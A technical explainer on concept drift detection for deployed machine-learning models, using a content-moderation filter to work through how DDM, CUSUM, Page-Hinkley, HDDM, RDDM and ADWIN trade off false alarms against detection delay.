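# Concept drift detection in deployed machine learning and what it cannot see

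## What drift is and what a deployed system records

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model receives once it is in use. A model learns from past examples, so it works only to the extent that new cases resemble them. That resemblance can fade when, for example, shoppers adopt a new way of paying or a factory sensor wears out and reads low. A drift detector applies a statistical test to a stream of numbers or cases and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed, so that somebody can look into the cause or retrain the model.

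The problem is older than the detectors now in use. *Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) described STAGGER, a program designed to distinguish noisy examples from signs of concept drift. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) described the FLORA programs, which learn only from a window of recent examples and store old concept descriptions in case an earlier situation returns. Since about 2000, most of the work has been in data stream mining, the study of algorithms for cases that arrive one after another in numbers too large to store.

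### A filter for forbidden posts

Suppose a social platform uses a filter to flag forbidden posts. The input, X, is the post. The prediction is the filter's output, either "forbidden" or "allowed". The label, Y, is the answer the platform stores as correct for that post. Reviewers label 1,000 posts a day, and on a normal day the prediction differs from the label on about 100 of them, an error rate of 10%.

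The posts form a data stream, which is a sequence of cases in order of arrival. Each case has an input, and some receive a label later. The inputs, predictions and recorded labels make up the monitored record, which is all the data available to a detector.

Even when nothing changes, the daily number of errors varies by chance. If 1,000 posts are labelled each day and each has an independent 10% chance of being an error, the count has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so daily counts of 90 and 110 are both unremarkable. A detector has to distinguish real changes from this noise.

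### Real drift and virtual drift

In this field a "concept" is a probability distribution. It is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each combination of post and label turns up at a given time. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, gave the definition that later work largely repeats: drift has occurred between two times if P(X, Y) differs between them for some X. The joint distribution splits into two factors,

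P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X),

where P(X) is the mix of posts that people send and P(Y|X) is the probability that a given post carries a given label. Either factor can move.

Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose dealers on the platform start using "candles" as a name for a banned drug. Reviewers used to label the post "candles tonight, message me" as "allowed", but once they learn the new meaning, they label the same text "forbidden". A filter that learned the old label now misclassifies the post.

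Virtual drift is a change in P(X). For example, political posts might rise from 10% of the stream to 30% during an election campaign, while reviewers label each kind of post as before. This can still increase the filter's error rate. If the filter is wrong on 28% of political posts and 8% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10% before the campaign and 0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 8% = 14% during it. A detector can find this change from the posts alone. The new meaning of "candles" may barely change the mix of texts, in which case a detector needs labels to find it.

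The two kinds of drift can also occur together, which Khan and Sadaoui (2026) call mixed drift in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. Older papers use "virtual drift" in several senses. In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat used it for drift that exists only in the computer's model, for instance because the training examples arrived in a skewed order or the model lacked a relevant feature. The term now usually means a change in P(X), the definition Gama and colleagues adopted.

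Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, record each case's arrival time, T, and show that drift exists exactly when the data and T are statistically dependent. Real drift is dependence between the label and T once the input is known. Someone who has read the "candles" post would guess its label better if they also knew the date, but the date would not help with a post about which nothing has changed.

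### Shapes of change

Drifts also differ in how they unfold. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives each drift a starting point, an end point and a width, the number of cases between the two.

A sudden drift has width zero. A government outlaws an organisation, and from that morning reviewers mark posts recruiting for it as forbidden.

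In a gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a while, and the probability that a case comes from the new one rises from 0 to 1. "Candles" would drift this way if dealers adopted the word a few at a time while other people went on selling actual candles. The error rate therefore changes gradually too. If the filter is wrong on 10% of posts under the old concept and 30% under the new, its error rate is 15% when a quarter of posts come from the new concept.

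In incremental drift, a single concept moves through many intermediate states, without such a mixture. For example, people may take a mild insult a little more seriously each month, so that the share of reviewers who mark it as forbidden gradually rises from 20% to 80%. Khan and Sadaoui note that some researchers treat this as a type of gradual drift, which is understandable because the two can look the same in the data at any one moment. A post that is labeled "forbidden" half the time may reflect an attitude halfway through a slow change, or it may contain a phrase that dealers and candle-makers use equally often.

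In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns, as the mix of political posts does with each campaign. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), however, reserves the word "drift" for unforeseeable change and treats the yearly swing between hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. This definition is reasonable for someone building a model, who can supply the season as an input, but less useful for someone running a detector, because a rule that compares this week with last week will react to the first week of a campaign whether or not anyone expected it. Gama and colleagues class a one-off deviation, such as a single unusual day, as an outlier, to which a model should not adapt.

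### Testing before training

The standard way to measure a model's accuracy on a stream is test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation, which respects the order of events. When a post arrives, the filter makes its prediction. When the label arrives, the evaluator records 1 for an error or 0 for a correct answer, and only then may the filter train on the post. The filter is therefore always tested on posts it has not learned from, and every labelled post serves for both testing and training, so no separate test set is needed. Cross-validation, the usual method for a fixed data set, shuffles the examples, and so would test the filter on Monday's posts after training it on posts from the following Friday.

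The prequential error after n posts is the sum of these ones and zeros divided by n. As the record grows, this average responds more slowly to change. If the filter has run for 100 days at a 10% error rate and the rate then jumps to 20%, the average ten days later is still only 10.9%. Evaluators therefore often compute the error over a sliding window of recent cases, or give cases less weight as they age. The practice goes back at least to FLORA3, the 1993 program, which classified each example before learning from it and tracked its accuracy over the last 20. Many detectors, including DDM, take this same stream of ones and zeros as input.

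### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alarm. Anyone who sets up a detector has to trade one against the other, and the filter can illustrate this. Suppose a simple detector raises an alarm on any day with more than a fixed number of errors among the 1,000 labelled posts, and the change to be caught is a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%. If errors are independent of one another, the binomial distribution gives these figures.

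| Alarm if errors in a day exceed | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | about a week | 1.2 days |
| 120 | about two months | 2 days |
| 130 | about three years | 6.5 days |

Pooling more data makes detection more reliable but can delay it. A detector that counts errors weekly and raises an alarm above 770 in 7,000 cases would give a false alarm about once in seven years and would almost certainly catch the rise in the first full week. But it cannot raise an alarm before the week is over, even if the error rate triples on Monday. Designing any detector involves choosing how many recent cases to examine and how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

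The same trade-off makes detectors hard to score. An alarm three weeks after a change may be a late detection or an unrelated false alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues set a maximum acceptable delay in advance and count an alarm within that period as a detection and any other alarm as false. They average the delay only over detected drifts, so a short average delay means little without the share of drifts missed.

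### The world, the recorded label and the intended target

These definitions all use a single symbol, Y, for the correct answer, but none specifies who supplies it. In Widmer and Kubat's description of the setting for the FLORA programs, the learner classifies an object and immediately afterwards "the correct answer is received". Gama and colleagues refer to the "true label", though they also warn that feedback can be late, unreliable, biased or costly.

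The single symbol does not distinguish the answer someone wants from the answer someone supplies. In an example from Gama and colleagues, a reader follows property news while looking for a flat, then buys one and starts looking for a holiday home. Articles about holiday homes become relevant, and articles about houses to live in stop being relevant. Gama and colleagues correctly count this as real drift, because the same person wants the answer and supplies it, so the reader's clicks change when the reader's wishes do.

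On a platform these are different people. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the traditional process. Policy experts write the rules, others turn the rules into annotation guidelines, annotators apply the guidelines to posts, and the labeled posts become the model's training data. Annotators disagree about particular posts, and when the guidelines change, relabeling the old data is often impractical.

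Three things can each change while the others stay the same. The first is what happens in the world, meaning what people post and what they mean by it. The second is the recorded label, the answer stored as correct, whoever or whatever produced it. The third is the intended target, the answer that those responsible for the filter now want for that post. Dealers may use "candles" for weeks before a reviewer notices, so the world changes but the labels do not. A new team of reviewers may misread a guideline, which changes the labels while users and policy stay the same. If the platform's managers decide to forbid advertisements for crash diets but nobody rewrites the guideline that the reviewers follow, only the intended target changes.

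The recorded label is often a proxy from the start. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that people reason about unobservable qualities, such as the "toxicity" of a comment, while models predict whatever proxy is available in an existing data set. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) examines how such proxies come about through interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. Validity was one of five criteria they tried to satisfy, alongside simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required, and some switched to another target when the first proved too hard to predict. This is a sensible way to get a working model out of limited data, but it means that the label can differ from what it was intended to measure before any drift occurs.

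The usual definition of drift covers changes in the world that appear in the inputs and changes in the recorded labels, but not changes in the intended target. If Y means the true answer, a change of policy alters P(Y|X) and is real drift by definition. But a detector computes with the labels in the database, and when those still follow the old policy, the distribution it estimates has not changed.

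Moderation policies do change in this way. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu assembled 50,000 posts from a domain in which users set men and women against each other, and graded each post's risk on a four-step scale. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts received a different grade, although their content was the same. The test set was built to study policy changes, so this does not mean that one post in five would change grade on a live platform. A detector can find the change in this data set because people regraded the posts under the new policy; the original grades alone would not show it.

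## Detectors that watch the error rate: DDM and its relatives

Test-then-train evaluation records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one, and the simplest way to look for drift is to watch for errors becoming more frequent. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which does this. DDM works with any classifier because it uses only whether each prediction was right, and it keeps just a few numbers in memory. According to the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), it was the first detector with separate warning and alarm levels.

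### How DDM decides

DDM starts counting at the beginning of the stream and starts again after every alarm. After case i it computes the running (prequential) error p_i and the standard deviation of that average:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

This formula comes from the binomial distribution and treats errors as independent. It measures how far an average over i cases typically strays by chance. For the filter's 10% error rate, s_i is 0.95 percentage points after 1,000 posts and 0.3 after 10,000.

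DDM also stores p_min and s_min, the values of p_i and s_i at the moment when their sum was lowest. As long as nothing changes, the sum tends to fall, because s_i shrinks as cases accumulate and because a model that goes on training should improve. After each new case DDM compares the current sum with the stored values:

- warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- alarm if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

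Once DDM issues a warning, the system starts saving incoming cases. If the sum drops back below the warning level, DDM treats the warning as false. If the sum reaches the alarm level, the system replaces the model with one trained only on the saved cases, and DDM clears its stored minimum. A common variant starts training the replacement at the warning, while the old model still makes the predictions.

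Gama, Medas and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence, but the second does not mean a 1% chance of a false alarm. Since s_i appears on the left of the inequality and is usually close to s_min, DDM raises the alarm when the average error rate has risen by about two standard deviations, not three. DDM also repeats the comparison after every case, and it compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, which may be low partly by chance.

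### A short history and a long one

Suppose the filter has run for 1,000 posts at a 10% error rate. The alarm threshold is then 10% + 3 × 0.95%, or about 12.85%. If the error rate now jumps to 20%, then in expected values p_i + s_i reaches the warning level after about 106 posts and the alarm level after about 240, when the running error is still only 11.9%. The new model would learn from the roughly 130 posts between the two levels. That might be enough for a small decision tree, but a platform would hardly replace a text filter based on so few. It would be more sensible to treat the alarm as a reason to investigate and collect more labels.

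If the same jump comes after 10,000 stable posts, the threshold is much tighter, at 10.9%, but the alarm still takes about 640 posts because the old posts hold the running error down. To raise the alarm, DDM needs a surplus of about 24 errors beyond the usual one in ten after 1,000 stable posts, 64 after 10,000 and 194 after 100,000. The surplus needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of stable posts. A jump to 20% produces one surplus error every ten posts, which gives delays of 240, 640 and 1,940 posts.

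A longer history can, however, help DDM detect a small rise, such as one to an error rate of 12%. If errors occurred at exactly their expected rate, DDM would never raise an alarm after 1,000 stable posts, because its average can approach 12% but the threshold stays at 12.85%. After 10,000 stable posts, it would raise one about 4,800 posts after the rise. That is still slow compared with the simple daily count in the previous section, which detected the same rise in two days with a limit of 120 errors.

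All these figures assume that errors are independent. *Dealing with Change*, a chapter in the textbook for the data-stream software MOA, calls this assumption "dubious, or patently false" in many streams, because they contain bursts of related events. If someone pastes the same misleading post into many threads after the filter's first 1,000 posts, 21 copies in a row are enough to set off DDM, even though they amount to a single mistake.

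### The original tests

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial data sets with 1,000 examples per concept. In most of them the drift is as large as possible, with every positive example becoming negative and vice versa. They combined DDM with a perceptron (which separates the classes with a straight line), a neural network and a decision tree, and measured the final model's error rate with and without detection. Five of the eight data sets show the range of results.

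| Data set | Perceptron, without → with DDM | Neural network, without → with DDM | Decision tree, without → with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 4.8% → 2.9% | 35.1% → 0.2% | 26.5% → 1.6% |
| SINE1 | 12.6% → 11.5% | 48.9% → 1.9% | 49.0% → 8.1% |
| MIXED | 10.0% → 11.1% | 24.0% → 6.5% | 49.1% → 46.5% |
| GAUSS | 38.4% → 38.6% | 39.5% → 15.0% | 38.0% → 14.4% |
| CIRCLES | 41.0% → 41.3% | 23.3% → 22.5% | 20.5% → 10.9% |

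The error rates near 50% are what one would expect from a model trained on contradictory examples, half labelled one way and half the other, so discarding the old half helps a great deal. But the benefit depends on the learner. The perceptron gained little on any data set and did slightly worse with DDM on three of the eight. A perceptron draws a straight line, which is a poor boundary for circles or overlapping clouds of points whichever examples it is trained on. The decision tree's result on MIXED is harder to explain. The tree stayed close to guessing even with detection, yet detection cut the neural network's error from 24% to 6.5%, so the new concept was learnable. Gama, Medas and colleagues do not discuss the tree's result.

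These numbers measure the detector and the learner together. They do not include the detection delay or the number of false alarms, which someone running DDM as an alarm would most want to know.

For a real stream, they used 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, covering May 1996 to December 1998. The task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Nobody knows whether or when drift occurred in these data, so they compared training sets instead. They tested a decision tree on the last day and, separately, on the last week. As a benchmark, they trained more than 130 trees for each test, dropping one more week of old data each time, and kept the best result. They needed the test answers to choose that result, so the benchmark shows only what was possible with the best choice of training data.

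| Test period | All data | Last year only | Cases chosen by DDM | Best training set found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | 18.7% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Last week | 23.5% | 24.7% | 19.9% | 19.0% |

Gama, Medas and colleagues call this result excellent, and it is encouraging, but the tests are very small. One day has 48 records, so the difference between 12.5% and 10.4% is one error (six against five). The weekly test is more informative. In 336 records, the model made 67 errors with DDM, 79 with all the data and 64 with the best set. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, found that a simpler method, retraining every 100 cases without a detector, gave the best or second-best accuracy on this stream and two other real ones, probably because neighbouring cases tend to share a label.

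The last of the original tests used ADULT, a data set from a census at one point in time, where the concept should be stable. DDM with a decision tree never raised an alarm, which is reassuring but covers only one data set and one learner. Pesaranghader and colleagues later ran DDM on much longer versions of MIXED, with 100,000 cases, 10% of the labels wrong and four reversals of the concept. With an incremental decision tree as the classifier, DDM on average caught 2.8 of the four drifts within the allowed 250 cases and raised 2.9 alarms that counted as false, though some of those were probably real drifts caught too late.

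### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley: adding up the surplus

One remedy for DDM's heavy average is to add up surplus errors directly. This is older than DDM by half a century: the statistician E. S. Page published the approach in 1954 for industrial inspection. In the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, x_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and z_t = (x_t − μ)/σ measures how far x_t lies from its normal mean μ in standard deviations. The test keeps one number, g, which starts at zero:

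g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when g_t > h

The constant k is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero while the error rate is stable. MOA's suggested value for k is half the change one wants to detect, in standard deviations, and its typical values for h are 3 to 5.

That advice would give the filter frequent false alarms. A single answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a jump from 10% to 20% is a third of a standard deviation and k is about 0.17. An error then adds 2.83 to the sum and a correct answer subtracts 0.5. Even with h at 5, two errors with no more than one correct answer between them trigger an alarm. On a normal day the filter makes 100 errors, and about one in five is followed by another within the next two posts, so the alarm would go off more than ten times. The threshold has to be much higher for a stream of frequent zeros and rare ones.

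The Page-Hinkley test is a variant that estimates the normal mean from the stream itself:

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed from t = 1 to T, with an alarm when m_T − min(m_1, …, m_T) > λ

Here x̄_t is the average of all values up to time t, δ is a small allowance per case and λ is the threshold. While the error rate is stable, each post lowers m by δ on average, so m stays near its minimum. When errors become more frequent, m rises. The software library CapyMOA sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default, so the filter must make 50 more errors than expected, plus the allowance, to trigger an alarm. CapyMOA also gives old values slightly less weight, which the figures here leave out. A jump to 20% would take about 710 posts to detect after 1,000 stable ones, 540 after 10,000 and 530 after 100,000. A longer history helps a little because new errors then raise x̄_t, the estimate of normal, more slowly.

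The results also depend on the detectors' settings, however. On the long MIXED streams, CUSUM caught all four drifts, with an average delay of about 91 cases and 0.3 false alarms. Page-Hinkley, its close relative, caught an average of only 2.3 of the four in time, with an average delay of 230 cases. Pesaranghader and colleagues used the default settings for both tests and note that both are sensitive to their settings.

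### HDDM: a different threshold

*Aprendiendo con detección de cambio online* (Frías Blanco, del Campo Ávila and colleagues, 2014) introduced HDDM, which keeps DDM's general scheme but replaces the normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality bounds how far the average of independent values is likely to stray from its expectation. It requires the values to lie within a fixed range but assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution.

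Like DDM, HDDM remembers the moment when the error rate plus a margin was lowest. It uses that moment as a cut point. If n cases came before the cut and m cases have come since, HDDM compares the average over the first n with the average over all n + m, and raises an alarm when

(average of all n + m) − (average of first n) ≥ √( m · ln(1/α) / (2n(n + m)) )

Frías Blanco and colleagues recommend α = 0.005 for the warning and α = 0.001 for the alarm. For a single test at a cut point fixed in advance, the chance of a false detection is at most α. HDDM instead picks the cut point from the data and repeats the test after every case, so this limit does not hold for the whole stream.

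When the history is long, HDDM needs a surplus of about √(m · ln(1/α)/2) errors, where m is the number of posts since the cut. The important difference from DDM is that this threshold depends on m and hardly at all on the number of posts before the cut. The same calculation for all three detectors, again in expected values, gives the following delays.

| Stable posts at 10% error | New error rate | DDM | Page-Hinkley (δ = 0.005, λ = 50) | HDDM (α = 0.001) |
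|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 240 posts | 710 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 640 | 540 | 360 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 1,940 | 530 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 4,800 | 4,300 | 63,000 |
| 100,000 | 12% | 10,700 | 3,400 | 9,500 |

HDDM does very well on the large jump after a long history but very badly on the small rise after 10,000 posts, which it would take two months to find. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, so it makes the same allowance for chance at a 10% error rate as at 50%, where averages fluctuate more. MOA says that tests based on this bound generally give few false alarms but detect slowly. HDDM does well on MIXED, where the drifts are huge. It caught all four after about 69 cases, with 1.3 false alarms.

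Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, added a version that gives recent cases more weight. They recommend the plain average for abrupt changes and the weighted one for gradual changes. On MIXED, however, where the changes are abrupt, the weighted version detected them faster. With a naive Bayes classifier, it needed 36 cases, compared with 84 for the plain average, but raised 1.8 false alarms, compared with 0.5.

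### RDDM: a shorter memory

The other remedy is to keep DDM's formula but shorten the history, as Roberto Barros and colleagues did in 2017 with the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM). Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, describe RDDM as an answer to DDM's loss of sensitivity over long periods. When a concept has lasted a long time, RDDM drops the old cases and recalculates p_i, s_i and the stored minimum from the recent ones. It also declares a drift if a warning lasts too long.

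Haug's *module change_detection.tornado.rddm* (2022) implements RDDM. By default, it cuts the record to 7,000 cases once the record reaches 40,000, and limits a warning to 1,400 cases. After 100,000 quiet posts, RDDM would therefore have 34,000 in its record and would catch the jump to 20% after about 710 posts instead of 1,940.

Those defaults also lower the warning and alarm levels to 1.773 and 2.258 standard deviations, from DDM's 2 and 3. (Khan and Sadaoui give RDDM the same levels as DDM.) When the jump comes after 1,000 stable posts, RDDM with the lower levels catches it in about 140 posts, compared with 240 for DDM, even though RDDM has not yet discarded any old posts. On the MIXED streams, RDDM caught nearly every drift, after 107 cases on average compared with DDM's 196, and raised 3.5 false alarms compared with 2.9. The drifts there were 20,000 cases apart, so the record would rarely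 have reached 40,000. Most of the improvement in that test therefore probably came from the lower levels, and changing one constant in DDM would produce much of it.

### Prompt labels and a single average

All these detectors need labels. Gama, Medas and colleagues assume that feedback follows each prediction, and the delays given above are counted in labelled posts. If the platform labelled 100 posts a day instead of 1,000, DDM would take more than six days to receive its 640 posts, and if the labels came two weeks late, the alarm would also come two weeks late. Frías Blanco and colleagues suggest that where labels are hard to get, HDDM could monitor the classifier's margin of confidence instead. This is possible because the test works on any bounded number, but the detector then no longer measures errors.

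These detectors also look for a rise in one average. If the error rate suddenly falls, DDM stores a new minimum and raises no alarm, even though the fall may also mean that the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that DDM also misses any drift in which one type of error grows while the other shrinks by as much.

Perhaps more often, the average moves only slightly. Suppose 50 of the filter's 1,000 daily posts are forbidden, and that it misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 90 permitted posts. New slang then doubles the misses to 20. The filter now lets through 40% of forbidden posts instead of 20%, which is a serious failure, but its overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11%. After 10,000 stable posts, DDM would need about 29,000 more, or roughly a month of posts, to raise an alarm.

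A variant called DDM-OCI addresses this case. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), it uses DDM's test statistic but tracks recall on the rarer class, which for the filter is the share of forbidden posts it catches. If DDM's ordinary rule were applied to forbidden posts alone after the same ten quiet days, it would raise the alarm after about 110 such posts, which would take a little over two days. The platform has to know in advance which average matters, and each extra average it monitors is another source of false alarms.

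## ADWIN: a window that adjusts its own length

RDDM stays sensitive by discarding old cases, but someone must choose in advance how many to keep. Keeping fewer lets a detector react faster but makes its estimate of the normal error rate less precise. A stream may be stable for months and then change three times in a week, so no fixed length suits all of it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which sets the length from the data. It keeps as many recent numbers as it can without finding evidence that their average has changed.

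### Testing every split

ADWIN reads one number at a time. CapyMOA's documentation notes that this is usually the model's prediction error, so for the filter it is the same stream of ones and zeros that DDM reads. After each number, ADWIN does the following:

1. It adds the number to the window, W.
2. It considers every way of splitting W into an older part, W₀, and a newer part, W₁, and compares their averages.
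3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, ε_cut, for any split, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. It then repeats the tests on what is left.

While nothing changes, the window grows and its average becomes a better estimate of the error rate. Bifet and Gavaldà used this estimate as well as the alarm. They used ADWIN to monitor a naive Bayes classifier's errors and, separately, inside the classifier to keep its probabilities up to date. Their later paper, *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, places ADWIN windows at the nodes of a decision tree, so that one branch can change while the others stay as they are.

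The comparison works in both directions, so ADWIN, unlike DDM, also raises an alarm when the error rate falls far enough. An alarm therefore does not by itself mean that the model has become worse, and one has to look at the two averages to find out.

### Two thresholds

Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of cases in the older and newer parts, and |W| their total. Both versions of the threshold use the quantity

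m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁)

which is always less than the smaller of n₀ and n₁, but only a little less when the other is much larger. With 10,000 old posts and 180 new ones, m is 177. The rigorous threshold is

ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4/δ′) ), with δ′ = δ/|W|

The user chooses only δ, a small probability that controls how readily ADWIN cuts the window. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which HDDM also uses. If the true average is the same in both parts, the chance that the observed averages differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ′ and solving for ε gives the formula with a 2 in place of the 4, so the published version sets a slightly higher threshold than necessary. ADWIN divides δ by |W| to get δ′ because a window of |W| numbers has |W| − 1 possible splits, and each is another chance to mistake noise for change.

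The quantity m is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths. Some later papers, including Khan and Sadaoui's, call it the harmonic mean, and implementing that description literally gives a threshold about 30% too low.

The rigorous threshold is overcautious for the same reason as HDDM's. It allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1, whereas errors at a rate of 10% have a variance of only 0.09. The threshold used in practice takes the observed variance of the window, σ²_W, instead:

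ε_cut = √( (2/m) · σ²_W · ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′), with δ′ = δ/ln|W|

If σ²_W were 1/4, the square root would have the same form as the rigorous threshold. The extra term matters when one part of the window is short, because an average of a few zeros and ones does not follow a normal distribution. The practical version also divides δ by ln|W| instead of the much larger |W|.

Menelaus, a Python library of drift detectors, includes both thresholds and uses the practical one by default. Its cautious option, recommended in a code comment for "totally rigorous performance guarantees", also divides δ by ln|W| rather than |W|, so it is less strict than the formula above.

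### The filter after a long quiet period

Suppose δ is 0.05 and ADWIN tests the window after every labelled post. The table shows how many new posts each detector needs to raise an alarm, again assuming errors occur at exactly their expected rate. The figures for DDM come from the previous section.

| Stable posts at 10% error | New error rate | DDM | ADWIN, practical threshold | ADWIN, rigorous threshold |
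|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 240 posts | 230 | 1,580 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 640 | 180 | 730 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 1,940 | 180 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 4,800 | 4,700 | never |
| 100,000 | 12% | 10,700 | 3,300 | 25,200 |

After 1,000 stable posts, DDM and the practical version of ADWIN detect drift about equally fast. After 10,000, ADWIN is more than three times as fast, because it compares the new posts directly with the old ones and so needs a surplus of only about 18 errors, compared with DDM's 64. A longer history slightly shortens ADWIN's delay by making its baseline more precise, but this gain stops once m depends only on the newer part of the window.

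ADWIN's advantage is much smaller for small changes. After 10,000 stable posts, it takes almost as long as DDM to detect a rise to 12%. After only 1,000, neither would detect it. ADWIN would need m to exceed 3,000, but m cannot exceed the number of old posts. The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the jump, as Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) also note in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, so a rise of two percentage points should take about 25 times as long to detect as a rise of ten. After 100,000 stable posts, the ratio is 18 with the practical threshold and 31 with the rigorous one.

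These delays do not show which detector raises fewer false alarms, and a δ of 0.05 is fairly permissive. CapyMOA and Menelaus both default to 0.002. With that value and the practical threshold, ADWIN takes about 450 posts to detect the jump to 20% after 1,000 stable posts, and about 285 after 10,000. This is slower than DDM after the short history but still more than twice as fast after the long one.

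### Storing the window in buckets

A direct implementation would store every number in the window and test thousands of splits after each new one. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore developed a more efficient version, ADWIN2, which libraries now usually provide under the name ADWIN. Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues describe ADWIN2's data structure, an exponential histogram, in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*.

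Each new number starts in its own bucket. When there are more buckets of one size than the limit allows, the program merges the two oldest into a bucket twice as large, which may cause a merge among the larger buckets. Older data therefore sit in larger buckets. Each bucket stores only the sum and variance of its numbers, and memory use grows with the logarithm of the window's length. With Menelaus's default limit of five buckets per size, a window of 10,000 numbers takes up 49 buckets and a window of a million takes up 76.

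ADWIN2 tests only the splits between buckets, so in a window of 10,000 it tests at most 48 splits instead of 9,999. This barely affects accuracy, because a change that ADWIN has just detected is usually recent. In the filter example, the change is 180 posts old at the first alarm. The buckets around the change hold 32 posts each, so the nearest split is at most 16 posts from the true change.

After an alarm, Menelaus removes one bucket at a time, starting with the oldest, instead of discarding the entire older part at once. It repeats the tests after each removal and stops as soon as no split exceeds the threshold. In the filter example, the evidence only just exceeds the threshold at the first alarm, so removing a few buckets is enough and thousands of old posts remain. As errors continue to arrive at the new rate, the program removes more. After 230 new posts, about 1,000 old ones are left,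 because the table shows that 230 new posts are only just enough to detect the jump against a history of that length. The window's average error rate is then still about 12%, well below the new rate of 20%. Someone who retrains the filter on the window immediately after the first alarm would be training mostly on the old concept.

This gradual trimming can also produce several alarms for one change. In an example from CapyMOA's documentation, the data changes once, at position 999, and ADWIN raises alarms at positions 1023 and 1055. Anyone counting drifts should treat such a cluster as one event.

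The two alarms are 32 positions apart because Menelaus runs the tests only after every 32nd number, as does River, another Python library. Many implementations skip tests like this to save time. Grulich and colleagues found that the original single-threaded program spent about 98% of its running time testing splits. For a filter with 1,000 labels a day, testing at every 32nd label adds at most 45 minutes to the delay, which hardly matters.

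How often ADWIN tests for change can matter more when the model adapts on its own. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive random forest, a group of continuously learning decision trees, each with an internal ADWIN that can trigger its replacement. A separate, external ADWIN monitored the errors of the whole forest. With River's defaults, the internal detectors tested after every case and the external one after every 32nd. The external detector then missed more than half of the jumps larger than 35 percentage points, and missed more as the jumps grew, because the forest adapted faster to large changes. When the external detector also tested after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of jumps larger than 30 points. Anyone monitoring a model that learns continuously should therefore change the default testing interval.

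### What Bifet and Gavaldà proved

Bifet and Gavaldà's theorem for the rigorous threshold has two parts, which hold at every step:

- **False positives.** If the true average has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- **False negatives.** If, for some split, the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or less with probability at least 1 − δ.

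The factor of 2 allows for noise. When the true difference is above 2ε_cut, the observed difference can fall below the threshold ε_cut only if the sampling error exceeds ε_cut, which is unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality.

The theorem assumes that the numbers are independent and lie in a known range, normally 0 to 1, but they can follow any distribution within it. Values on another scale have to be rescaled first. CapyMOA's example omits this step and uses numbers from 4 to 7.

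Both parts of the theorem guarantee less than they may seem to. For the jump from 10% to 20% after 10,000 stable posts, the theorem guarantees detection only after about 3,860 new posts, when the true difference exceeds 2ε_cut, although the rigorous version would typically raise the alarm after 730. If the same jump comes after 1,000 stable posts, the theorem never guarantees detection.

The limit on false positives applies to each step separately. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 posts a day, it allows an average of 50 false cuts a day. The real number should be far lower because Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, but the theorem does not prove that. With δ = 0.002 and a test every 32 posts, the limit is an average of one false cut every 16 days. Menelaus's documentation gives the two probabilities without mentioning that the false positive limit applies per step and the other applies only to sufficiently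 large changes.

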